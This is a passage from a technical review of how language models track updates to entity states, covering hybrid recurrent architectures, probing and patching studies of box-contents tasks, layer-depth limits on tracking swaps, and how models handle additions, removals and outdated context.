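This design needs moderately more memory. Each attention head stores four vectors per token instead of two, but Song and colleagues used fewer heads to keep the number of parameters about equal, so the largest model stored 36 vectors per token in each layer, against 32 in the standard version. For each new token, the model must also revise the lookahead keys of all earlier tokens. Implementing this directly would make the computation needed for training grow with the cube of the text's length, but the researchers found an equivalent method for which it grows with the square, as in ordinary attention.

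These gains are on general text, and Song and colleagues did not test updates to entities. The better predictions could mean that the models learned to discount outdated information, but they could equally come from other uses of the later context.

### Recurrent and hybrid models

A recurrent layer doesn't keep a separate entry for every past token. It has one memory of fixed size, which it modifies at each token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, combine such layers with attention in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers use a design called Gated DeltaNet, whose memory is a matrix *S*:

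$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\left(I-2\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top}\right)+v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_tq_t .$$

The layer computes the key, value and query from the current token, along with two numbers between 0 and 1. The number α sets how much of the old memory is kept, and β controls how the content stored under the current key changes. The key has length 1, so multiplying the memory by a key retrieves the content stored under that key.

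When β is 1/2, the formula gives $S_tk_t=v_t$, so the new value replaces the old one under that key. If a layer had one key for the location of the peach, the third sentence of the example could replace Box 1 with Box 3, though a trained model may not organise its memory so neatly. When β is close to 1, the update can instead swap two entries of the memory, because with $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ the matrix $I-2kk^{\top}$ exchanges them.

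Updating the memory doesn't change the layer's earlier outputs. The output $y_t$ depends on $S_t$, which depends only on tokens up to *t*, and the layer never revises $y_t$ afterward. The hidden state at the first "peach" is therefore as fixed as in a decoder. In a recurrent layer, a later token can read only the current memory, from which an update may have removed the old location. With attention, it can read the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, including those that carry outdated states. In a hybrid model, later tokens can read both the memory and the stored keys and values.

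Merrill and colleagues compared small four-layer models on three tasks written as short programs. In the first, five variables start with the values 0 to 4, a series of assignments moves the values around, and the model must give the final value of one variable. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. In the second, the model must give one entry in a list of zeros and ones. The third combines the first two. The variables hold positions in the list, the program swaps these positions between variables, and the model must give the entry at one variable's final position.

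| Task | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value after 4 updates | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Final value after 128 updates | 23.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Entry in a list of 128 | 96.5% | 67.6% | 100% |
| 128 swaps, then an entry in a list of 128 | 54.3% | 63.7% | 100% |

The recurrent model had trouble with the long list because its memory has a fixed size. In the full Olmo Hybrid, that memory takes about 1 megabyte per layer regardless of text length, while a common form of attention needs about 128 megabytes per layer for 32,000 tokens of text. The transformer could find entries in the list but failed to track the updates.

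That weakness is expected in theory, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track arbitrary sequences of swaps among five items as the sequences grow without limit, assuming a widely held conjecture about computational complexity. The theorem doesn't explain a score of 51.2% after only four updates, so part of the gap is probably due to what this small transformer learned. The table shows each model's best run from a search over training settings, and a typical run may have done worse.

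Overwriting memory alone was not enough. When Merrill and colleagues removed the factor of 2 in front of β, the layers could still replace old values but could no longer exchange entries. On the first task, accuracy after 128 updates fell to 22.3% in the recurrent model and 36.3% in the hybrid.

Olmo Hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as Olmo 3, a transformer of similar size and training, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test of retrieval and reasoning in long texts, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens (76.9 against 70.9) when both models used the same method to extend their context length, but lower at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8). Neither test separately measures how well a model updates entity states.

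To find the source of the hybrid's advantage, Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave both models the same prefixes and compared the probabilities they assigned to the actual next token. In prose, the hybrid's probability was on average about 3.9% higher for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% for function words, such as "the" and "of". The advantage almost disappeared where the text repeated a long earlier passage, which attention can copy. Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help most when a prediction depends on the current situation in the text.

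Their controlled tests support part of this explanation. In one, the model reads about two people with different attributes, followed by 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, and must identify which person has a certain attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some intermediate ones. In another test, the model must produce the bracket or tag that closes an earlier one. The transformer did better at every distance on this test, so the hybrid's advantage does not extend to everything a model must remember from far back. The attributes in the first test also never change, so a model could pass it by keeping the link between a person and an attribute, without being able to replace that link after an update.

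## Where and when the revised state is computed

In the peach example, a decoder could compute the revised state while processing the update, at the "3" in position 20 or the full stop after it. It could also do so later, either at the next mention of a box that the update changed ("Box 3" in the unfinished last sentence) or at the query position, the final "the".

Nothing before the question shows which box it will be about, so probes for the other boxes can help distinguish eager from lazy computation. Patching is another test. If the hidden states at the full stop already encode the complete new arrangement, replacing them with those from a text with a different move should change the answers about every box that differs between the two texts.

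### Probes before and at the question

Tang and colleagues ran the probing test on CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on code, and on the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Their texts followed Kim and Schuster's box task. At each layer, they trained three sets of probes on the hidden state at the final "the". For each of the 100 possible objects, a global probe predicted which of the seven boxes held the object, or "not present". A local probe predicted whether the object was in the queried box, and a mention probe predicted whether the object was mentioned in the text. Most of the 100 objects are missing from any given text, so they also scored the probes on the mentioned objects alone.

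On those objects, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached almost 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Some of the global probes' margin above chance may come from the queried box, since its number and contents are available at that token. The mention probes were also accurate, so the final hidden state holds information about objects in other boxes, but not about which box each one is in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

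These results do not rule out eager computation. A model could work out the contents of each box as it reads, store the results at separate tokens, and retrieve only the queried box at the end. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the box number in each operation. In "Put the watch into Box 1", the "1" has the whole history of Box 1 in its prefix, and the probe had to identify what the box held at that point. Recall is the share of the box's objects that the probe found, and precision is the share of the objects it reported that were in the box.

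| Model | Token | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | box number in an operation | 29% | 13% |
| CodeLlama-13B | box number in the question | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | final "the" | 63% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | box number in an operation | 51% | 15% |

When probes of CodeLlama-13B were applied at an operation, 87% of the objects they placed in a box were not there. Probes at the box number in the question did no better overall, which counts against the idea that the model computes the revised state at the next mention of the box. The contents became much easier to decode only at the final "the", two words later.

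There are two reasons for caution. First, Tang and colleagues probed the box numbers only in the last layer, because accuracy at the final "the" had peaked near the end of the network. The last layer at a box number mainly serves to predict the next token, usually punctuation, so a state the model computed in its middle layers may have faded by then. Second, other probes did find a record in earlier layers of what an operation does to the object it names, though marks for removed objects did not accumulate from one phrase to the next.

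The models were also not very good at the task. With the prompt used in the probing experiments, which had no worked examples, CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents of non-empty boxes in 2.4% to 28.5% of cases, depending on how many operations had affected the box. Llama-3.1-70B was correct in 26.4% to 56.3% of cases, counting empty boxes too. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised this to between 57.3% and 91.3%. A model that tracks the boxes more reliably might track them differently.

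### One operation at a time, or all at once

The model could still apply the operations in order at the final token, across successive layers. Suppose the peach starts in Box 1, then someone puts a watch into the box and removes the peach. If the model works this way, its hidden states at the final token should represent the peach alone in some early layer, both objects in a later one, and the watch alone after that.

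Tang and colleagues trained probes at the final "the" for each earlier state of the queried box and tested them on texts that the model had answered correctly. If the model processes the operations step by step, the probes for earlier states should peak in earlier layers. If it combines all the operations at once, the intermediate states never exist at that token. Probes for those states would still beat chance, because the states share objects with the final state, but the probes' accuracy would rise in the same layers as the final-state probe's and stay lower. Both models showed the second pattern regardless of the number of operations, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the models combine the operations in parallel.

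The model can process the operations in parallel here because each one names both its object and its box. It can gather the relevant operations at the last token without first computing the result of any other operation.

### Patching after a swap and at the answer

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests updates that move objects without naming them. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction then swaps the contents of Boxes R and S, and a question asks what one of the boxes contains. To answer "sock" for Box R, a model has to combine the swap with the opening description. The study covered four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

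Oh and Demberg patched in hidden states from a text with a different outcome, either at the full stop that ends the swap sentence or at the colon after "Answer", and tested questions about all three boxes. Patching the full stop had a limited effect, and only for the box singled out in the swap experiment. Patching the colon had a stronger effect that was consistent across the three boxes. They conclude that information about the swap is present before the question, but that the model determines which object is where mainly when it retrieves the answer.

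The stronger effect at the colon is weak evidence by itself. The last-layer hidden state there determines the answer, so replacing it in a late enough layer must change the answer however the model computed it. The narrow effect at the full stop is more informative, because patching in a finished new arrangement should have affected every box. However, a model that computes the new arrangement during the swap sentence could store it across several tokens, and patching only the full stop would then transfer only part of it.

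Tracing how information reached the answer supports the same conclusion. Oh and Demberg varied one word at a time over 300 examples and traced where its identity affected the output. The identities of the two swapped boxes affected it mainly from the swap sentence onward. The sock's identity went directly from the word "sock" in the opening description to the answer position, in the later layers. The model therefore uses an early hidden state that contains nothing about the swap, and the later tokens determine which one it uses. If the model had built an updated record for Box R, the sock's identity should have passed through a token in or after the swap sentence. The results were similar with more boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

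Tang and colleagues suspected that models compute lazily, without keeping a running record, because the operations name every object. Oh and Demberg's results weaken this explanation, since the swap in their texts names only boxes and the models still deferred the computation. But only one swap affects the answer, so deferring it takes little extra computation.

### The same delay in arithmetic

A decoder that reads 42 + 20 − 15 could add the first two numbers at the "20" and store the result there. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested whether Llama-3-8B needs to do this. After 15 of the model's 32 layers, they replaced the hidden state at each token with its average over many sums that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. This erased any information the token held about the other numbers. In the next two layers, only the last token could attend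 to the numbers, and after that it could no longer attend to them. On additions of three numbers, the restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model gets right.

The restricted model failed when the numbers came in a story, and it also failed on short Python programs. In one story template, John has some cookies and gives some to Jane, and the model must state how many he has now. The full model was right 99.4% of the time, but the restricted one got only 2.0% of those cases. The model evidently does some necessary computation at earlier tokens in the cookie story, which resembles an entity update more closely than a bare sum does. That computation may only link each number to a person, with the subtraction still done at the end.

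Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used probes at every token and layer to test whether models compute values before writing out their steps. The models solved chained problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote anything, probes could read a value stated in the problem with 100% accuracy, but their best accuracy was 50.5% for a value that needed one addition and 17.9% for one that needed two. Both computed values became almost perfectly readable as the model wrote its steps. Probe accuracy never exceeded 44% for a variable that the answer did not depend on.

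The 17.9% is probably no better than always guessing the most common digit, because five of the nine models scored the same 17.8% on that value. The figure for one addition suggests that the models do some early calculation, though it varied widely, from 28.9% in Mistral-Nemo to 67.4% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The models had also seen worked examples with written steps, so they had little need to calculate in advance.

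### The depth budget

If a model leaves a computation until the last token, it must finish it in the layers that remain in a single pass. In Mamidanna and colleagues' experiment, the last token collected the numbers in layers 16 and 17 and had 15 layers left. A model that writes out its reasoning gets another pass with each new token, but a direct answer has to come from a single pass.

This limit is tighter when the updates depend on one another. A model can evaluate a dozen sentences like "Put the watch into Box 1" in parallel, but swaps are harder. Suppose someone swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, then of Boxes 2 and 3, then of Boxes 3 and 4. To find out what is in Box 4, the model has to trace the contents back to Box 3, then Box 2, then Box 1, and each lookup depends on the one before. If the last token follows this chain by itself, it can therefore take only one step per layer.

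A faster method merges neighbouring swaps before anyone asks about a box. The first two swaps combine into a single rearrangement of three boxes, which the model can compute without knowing what the boxes contain. It can merge pairs of updates, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes four rounds for twelve updates instead of twelve. The drawback for a lazy model is that much of the merging has to happen at tokens in the middle of the text.

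Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved how many layers such a method needs. For any system with a fixed, finite set of states, there is a causally masked transformer that can process *n* steps with

$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 steps and 80 layers for 262,144. The proof assumes a simplified form of attention that puts all its weight on the best-matching tokens, and it shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

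Merrill and Sabharwal then trained models with 6 to 24 layers to track rearrangements of five items, and recorded the longest sequence that each depth could handle with at least 95% accuracy. The results fitted

$$\text{layers}=4.8\log_2 n-15.8,$$

so each doubling of the sequence took about five more layers. At 24 layers, the fit gives roughly 310 steps. Adding width was far less effective. In six-layer models, doubling the length of the hidden-state vectors added only about seven steps.

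General-purpose models without such training reach their limit much sooner. The 2024 study *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* asked models for the result of chained additions and subtractions with no written steps. Qwen2.5-72B solved more than half of the five-step problems, while models with about 7 billion parameters hardly ever solved a multi-step problem.

The kind of update matters as much as the number of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates assignments that state the new value, such as x = 4, from increments, such as x = x + 5, and from swaps. Only the first kind can be computed without the old value. Moving a named object to a numbered box is also of the first kind, because the sentence gives the object's new location. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and its hybrid version, were right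 about 90% of the time when later assignments stated new values, but did no better than chance on texts of any length with swaps.

In the same benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well when assignments stated the new value. On increments and swaps, which depend on earlier values, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The limit is much higher than it was, but dependent updates are still harder.

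Theory predicts part of this. The limit on tracking arbitrary swaps with a fixed number of layers does not apply to increments that wrap around at a maximum, which a transformer can in principle handle. But what a transformer can express does not reliably predict what it learns. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) notes that the known classes of expressible tasks do not match the tasks on which trained transformers generalize to longer inputs.

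### Models trained to update after every step

Transformers can learn to update eagerly when training requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models, mostly 160-million-parameter Pythia models, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after every step, so they had to compute the current state at each token, regardless of what came next.

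Probes and patching showed how the models computed the arrangement. If a model applied one rearrangement per layer, the number of positions with a readable arrangement would grow by the same amount in each layer, whereas if it merged neighbouring groups of rearrangements, that number would double. Probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, which is consistent with merging.

For the patching test, Li, Guo and Andreas ran the model on one of two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They then replaced its hidden states with those from the other sequence, from the start of the text up to some position. In deeper layers, they had to replace exponentially longer stretches to get the other sequence's answer, because the information about the first rearrangement had already moved further right. They found no sign of step-by-step processing or of a method that combines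 all the rearrangements at once.

In their early layers, some of the models computed whether the rearrangement was equivalent to an odd or an even number of pairwise swaps, then found the rest by merging. These models generally performed worse on long sequences. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to use merging alone, while those trained from scratch tended to use the odd-even shortcut first.

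Ordinary text puts much less pressure on a model to update the state. After "Move the peach to Box 3", the next token is a full stop, which a model can predict without tracking where anything is. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the delay in arithmetic. Training rewards a model at each token for predicting the next one, and this may leave little capacity for computing results that become useful only later.

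The layer test that Tang and colleagues used counts against one-by-one processing, but it cannot distinguish merging from a single parallel step. A merged hidden state represents what a group of operations does, not what a box contained partway through, so the last token would show no earlier box states in either case. The main evidence against merging is the poor results at the operations' box numbers, and those results come from the last layer alone.

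### How far the findings carry

The largest model in these probing and patching experiments on boxes has 70 billion parameters, and larger models may prepare more in advance. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* showed with synthetic data that a transformer can learn to compute things early for later use. Tang and colleagues' probes at the operations found 51% of a box's contents in Llama-3.1-70B, against 29% in CodeLlama-13B. But precision was nearly the same, and the two models differ in training as well as size, so this is at most weak evidence that larger models prepare more.

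Behaviour gives some indirect evidence about other models. *When Context Changes* (2026) repeatedly reassigned the same variable and asked for its current value. Models with about 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o tolerated more reassignments than smaller models but still made errors at 64, although they answered every prompt of the same length correctly when it contained no reassignments. If a model kept only one current value for each variable, there would be no obvious reason for its accuracy to fall as old values accumulated. Newer models do well on long lists of such assignments, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they update the value early or have become better at working it out from the history at the end.

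The box texts are also unusual in that the operations are random and the question could be about any box, which favours waiting for the question before computing a box's state. The best evidence for eager computation in an ordinary language model still comes from Li's order-cancellation prompts, where it was easy to predict which result would be useful.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) examined 304 points in 258 real conversations where a detail of a request changed. Probes could read the old value at its original mention with 86.8% to 89.8% accuracy, depending on the model, and the new value at its own mention with 88.5% to 94.1%. At the query position, where the model had to act, a probe for which value was current did little better than chance. This fits the view that models do not overwrite the old value when they read the new one. It also means that a model can have a usable answer at the query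 position even when a simple probe cannot detect which value is current.

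## How additions, removals and swaps are worked out

Suppose a text puts a peach in Box 1, later says "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The model should name both objects. The peach hasn't moved since the opening description, so the model only has to find the right earlier sentence. Models handle the watch in much the same way, and removals and swaps build on the same kind of lookup.

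### Finding an object that has not moved

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced this lookup in Llama-7B. Each text described objects in seven lettered boxes, with no later changes, and ended with a question about one box. Using path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component passes to another, they identified 72 attention heads in four groups. When they replaced the output of every other head with an average, the model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the full model. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, it answered almost none correctly.

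For a text that says "The apple is in Box F" and ends with "Box F contains the", the groups act in this order:

- Group D, at the first "F", gathers information about the sentence it is in.
- Group C, at the "F" in the question, attends to the first "F" and picks up the position of the object.
- Group B, at the final "the", attends to the "F" in the question and collects that position.
- Group A, also at the final "the", uses the position to attend to "apple" and makes that word more likely.

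The answer therefore comes from the word "apple" itself. Groups B and C mostly pass along the object's position. Prakash and colleagues showed this by running the model on a question about the third object in a list, then patching the output of these heads into its run on a text with other objects and another question. The model named the third object in the new text.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a similar process in larger models and described it in general terms as a lookback. The model copies one reference to two places. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token together with some content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the content is used. The pointer shapes the later token's query and the address shapes the earlier token's key, so the two match and attention brings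 the payload forward. These references are ordering IDs, which mark a character, object or drink as the first or second of its kind.

In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes hers contains. A second story introduced Carla first and used different drinks, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the hidden state at the final colon from the second story into the first, one layer at a time, in Llama-3-70B. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because the state already held the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The state from those layers held a pointer to the first drink, and the model applied it to the drinks in the original story.

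The study also includes a case where a later sentence changes the answer. Bob doesn't know what Carla's container holds unless the text adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model seems to store a marker at the new sentence and look it up from the question. Patching the new sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to patch both to change the answer, as expected if a pointer in one place must match an address in the other. They are less sure what the lookup retrieves, because stories with only two characters aren't enough to determine it.

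"Position" in these accounts means order of mention. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and measured how the hidden state at the last token changes when the question moves from one fact to another. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added the average to the hidden state for a list with new names and foods. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the answer from the intended position in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random changes of the same size almost never produced the intended answer.

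Position is counted by fact rather than by name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the hidden state was closer to the pattern for the fact's position than to the pattern for the name's position.

In the patching experiments of *Mixing Mechanisms*, order of mention accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers in the middle of a list of 20 pairs, and many of the other answers came from nearby pairs. After "Tim loves tea", the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by finding a copy of "tea" stored at "Tim", because the causal mask prevents "Tim" from receiving information from later words. *Mixing Mechanisms* therefore proposes that models also use direct pointers to the answer.

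### Additions

Tang and colleagues traced two circuits in CodeLlama-13B, one for objects in the opening description and one for objects that a "Put" sentence adds. Both circuits contain the four groups. In "Put the watch into Box 1", Group D links the watch to the box at the "1". The other groups then carry the watch's position to the final "the", and Group A retrieves the word "watch".

| Group | Heads for the opening description | Heads for an addition | Overlap |
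|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 37 | some |
| B | 26 | 20 | some |
| C | 25 | 40 | very little |
| D | 10 | 21 | very little |

The overlap is between two circuits in the same model, so it does not show how many of Llama-7B's 72 heads have counterparts here. Different heads can also perform the same function. When Tang and colleagues replaced one group at a time with its counterpart from the other circuit, Group D preserved accuracy best, even though its two versions share hardly any heads.

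The circuits also send position information in the same form. One test text put an apple in Box 1 and a jade in Box 2, then added a map to Box 3 and a photo to Box 1. The right answers for Box 1 were "apple" and "photo". The researchers patched the last token with a hidden state from a text where the answers were the second object described and the first object added. This moved the predictions to "jade" and "map". They then repeated the test, patching only the directions in the hidden state that carry position for described objects. Those directions worked equally well for added objects, and the directions for added objects worked equally well for described ones, so the model seems to treat an addition as another placement.

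CodeLlama-13B usually fails on additions when the answer has to include both old and new objects. Its first word was a correct object in 91% of cases, but its complete answer was right in only about 19%. It often listed either the original contents or the added objects, and rarely both. Tang and colleagues traced the circuits on texts where the first word was correct, so the circuits explain how the model finds one object, but not how it would assemble the full list.

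### Removals

The instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2" cannot erase the jar from the opening description, and later tokens can still attend to it there. *When Context Changes* found in five models that updates shift attention toward old values, so there is a real risk that the model will still include the jar in its answer. Computation at tokens after the description has to keep it out.

Tang and colleagues first compared each object's logit, the score the model converts into a probability, with and without a removal sentence. In CodeLlama-13B, adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, perhaps because it made clear that the answer should be an object. The removed object's logit rose much less, so the object fell in the ranking.

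If the apple was in Box 1 and the text removed it from there, "apple" also became a less likely answer for Box 0, relative to the other objects. This does no harm in the standard task, because each object is in only one box, so an object that leaves its box is gone from all of them. Most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested showed the same pattern, including two with no code in their pretraining.

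To find where the model records a removal, Tang and colleagues trained a three-way probe for each of the 700 object-box pairs. Each probe classified the object as never having been in the box, currently in it, or removed from it. The probes read the hidden state at either the object or the box number in each sentence. Both positions held the information in the early layers, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. Most errors at the object came from moves such as "Move the apple in Box 1 to Box 2", where both box numbers come after the object.

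The researchers then tested which of these marks the model uses. They took 100 texts that the model had answered correctly, erased the part of the hidden state that the probe responds to at one token and layer, and let the model continue. Erasing the mark at the object in an early layer brought the removed object back into the answer. Erasing it at the box number did not, even across many layers, and neither did pushing the hidden state there toward "present". Yet the probe had been more accurate overall at the box number than at the object.

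Because of the causal mask, a mark at the object cannot be specific to the box that the instruction names. The hidden state at "jar" in "Remove the jar" is the same whether the sentence continues "from Box 2" or "from Box 5", though it could include the jar's original location. Tang and colleagues always put the object before the box, which leaves open whether "From Box 2, remove the jar" would produce a more specific mark.

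### Errors that the removal mark predicts

If a removal applies to the object everywhere, the model should fail on some texts that the standard task leaves out. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three cases. In the table, a failure means the model wrongly treated the object as gone. The repair rate is the share of those failures that the researchers fixed by erasing the mark at the object in whichever single layer worked best.

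| Case | CodeLlama-13B: failures | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failures | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

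Removing the hat from Box 0 should change nothing, because Box 0 never held one. Yet the smaller model dropped the hat from Box 3 in 84% of these texts, and the larger one did so in 49%. CodeLlama-13B also omits objects in ordinary removal texts, but it still names 83% of the objects it should in those texts, so general weakness explains only a small part of its failures.

The repairs for the hat and the pills are good evidence that the mark causes many of these errors, although choosing the best layer afterwards makes the repairs look more effective than they were. Between about a quarter and two fifths of the failures remained, so the mark may not be the only cause.

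Errors about the returned peach are harder to repair because the model also has to work out which operation came last, and erasing a mark doesn't provide that order. Llama-3.1-70B failed in only 1% of these cases, or about three texts, so its 50% repair rate is nearly meaningless. Its success in the rest shows that, in the larger model, a later "Put" can evidently outweigh the mark.

It is still unknown how the mark lowers the object's score at the answer. Tang and colleagues tested whether removals use order of mention, as additions do, by patching in a removal sentence that targeted a different place in the list. The suppression moved to the object at that place in at most about 15% of cases. The wider effects of a removal depend on the prompt. In CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-9B, a removal from another box had a stronger effect when that box was close to the queried one in the list. When the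 prompt included two worked examples, this pattern largely disappeared in CodeLlama-13B but remained in Gemma-2-9B.

### Moves

A move works like a removal combined with an addition. Erasing the "removed" mark at the object brought the object back into the answer for its old box. Erasing the "present" mark at the destination's number took the object out of the answer for its new box. In the peach example, "Move the peach to Box 3", the model would therefore mark the peach as removed at position 17 and as present in Box 3 at position 20.

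If the mark at position 17 counts against the peach in every box, it should also make "peach" less likely as an answer for Box 3. For the model to answer correctly, the "present" mark at position 20 has to outweigh the mark at position 17, much as a later "Put" must outweigh an earlier removal.

### Swaps

An instruction to swap the contents of two boxes names no object, so there is no object token in it for the model to mark. Oh and Demberg propose that the model keeps the original bindings and changes which one it looks up. Their account uses the binding IDs of Feng and Steinhardt, the internal tags shared by a box and its object. If a swap exchanges the contents of the boxes with IDs *i* and *j*, a question about the box with ID *k* leads to the object with ID $\rho_{i,j}(k)$. The swap exchanges two IDs and leaves the rest alone:

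$$\rho_{i,j}(i)=j,\qquad \rho_{i,j}(j)=i,\qquad \rho_{i,j}(k)=k\ \text{ for every other ID } k.$$

In their example, Box R contains a rabbit (ID 0), Box S a sock (ID 1) and Box T a toy (ID 2), and the text then swaps the contents of R and S. For a question about Box R, the model starts with ID 0, and $\rho_{0,1}(0)=1$ leads it to the sock. A question about Box S leads it to the rabbit in the same way. For Box T, $\rho_{0,1}(2)=2$, so the answer is still the toy. The words "rabbit" and "sock" keep their original tags.

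Oh and Demberg used path patching to find a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B. With only these heads active, the model ranked the right object above the other candidates in 89% of cases, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads, which is about chance for three objects. One head carries information about the swap forward from the swap sentence, and nine use it to update the position. Another 17 then select where to look for the answer, and the remaining 11 retrieve the object.

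To test the 17 selecting heads, the researchers patched only their attention weights at the colon after "Answer", using weights from a text whose answer, "egg", was the first object in the list. In the original text, the first object was the rabbit and the right answer was the sock. The patch raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. The researchers also patched from a control text that had different objects but had its answer in the same place as the original. This raised the logit of the control text's answer, again "egg", by only 0.26. The selecting heads thus determine which place in the text the answer comes from, and patching them does not bring in the other text's object.

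A rise of 6.79 is large but would not always change the answer by itself, because the correct object led the other candidates by 8.87 on average in the unmodified model.

The four models tested differ in how they make this selection. If it depends on matching binding IDs, either changing the ID in the query at the colon or exchanging the IDs in the keys of the earlier boxes and objects should redirect attention to another object. Doing both should restore the match and leave attention where it was. The table shows the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the new target and attention to the original one. A value of 2.66 means the ratio grew about 14-fold.

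| Model | Random change | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B fits the prediction well. Gemma-3-12B shows the same pattern, but too weakly to add much support. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, changing the query had no more effect than a random change, and in the smaller Llama model it had the opposite effect to the one predicted. Changing the keys redirected attention in both Llama models, and changing the query as well did not cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models carry the binding information mainly in the keys. Their method assumes that an ID corresponds to a simple direction in the vectors, so it could have missed a query signal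 in another form.

The smallest Llama model answered only 71% of the swap questions correctly, but excluding its wrong answers gave almost the same results. Small circuits also recovered most of the other models' performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 40 of 1,024 heads reached 84% accuracy, compared with 99% for the full model.

If more than one swap affected the answer, the model would have to apply the remappings in reverse order. Suppose the text swaps R and S, then S and T, and asks about Box T. The later swap maps ID 2 to ID 1, and the earlier one maps ID 1 to ID 0, which is the rabbit. Applying the earlier swap first would leave ID 2 unchanged, and the later one would then wrongly give the sock. Only one swap ever affects the answer in Oh and Demberg's texts, so their experiments do not show whether models can chain the remappings in this way.

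## Outdated states that remain in the context

In the peach example, the outdated link between the peach and Box 1 stays in the key-value cache after the move. Marks like those Tang and colleagues found for removals can count against it, but whenever the model retrieves the peach's location at a later token, it has to give the current location more weight than the outdated one.

*When Context Changes* works out what this costs in a simplified model with one attention layer, which copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose the match score of the current value is higher than that of each of *k* old values by a lead of Δ. The probability of copying the current value instead of an old one is then

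$$P=\frac{1}{1+k\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

With a lead of 3, the current value wins 95% of the time against one old value, 50% against 20 and 24% against 64. It would need a lead of about 7 to win 95% of the time against 64. A real model has many layers and could learn to widen the lead as updates accumulate, so training may offset the decline that the formula describes.

### A reading that the sentence rules out

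Ding's experiment with garden-path sentences shows that outdated states affect later text. Ding followed sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" with a new sentence and compared two openings for it, "While the nurse washed the baby," and "While the nurse washed, the baby". The nurse washes the baby only in the first. If the abandoned reading, in which the man hunted the deer, persists, the first opening should become more likely.

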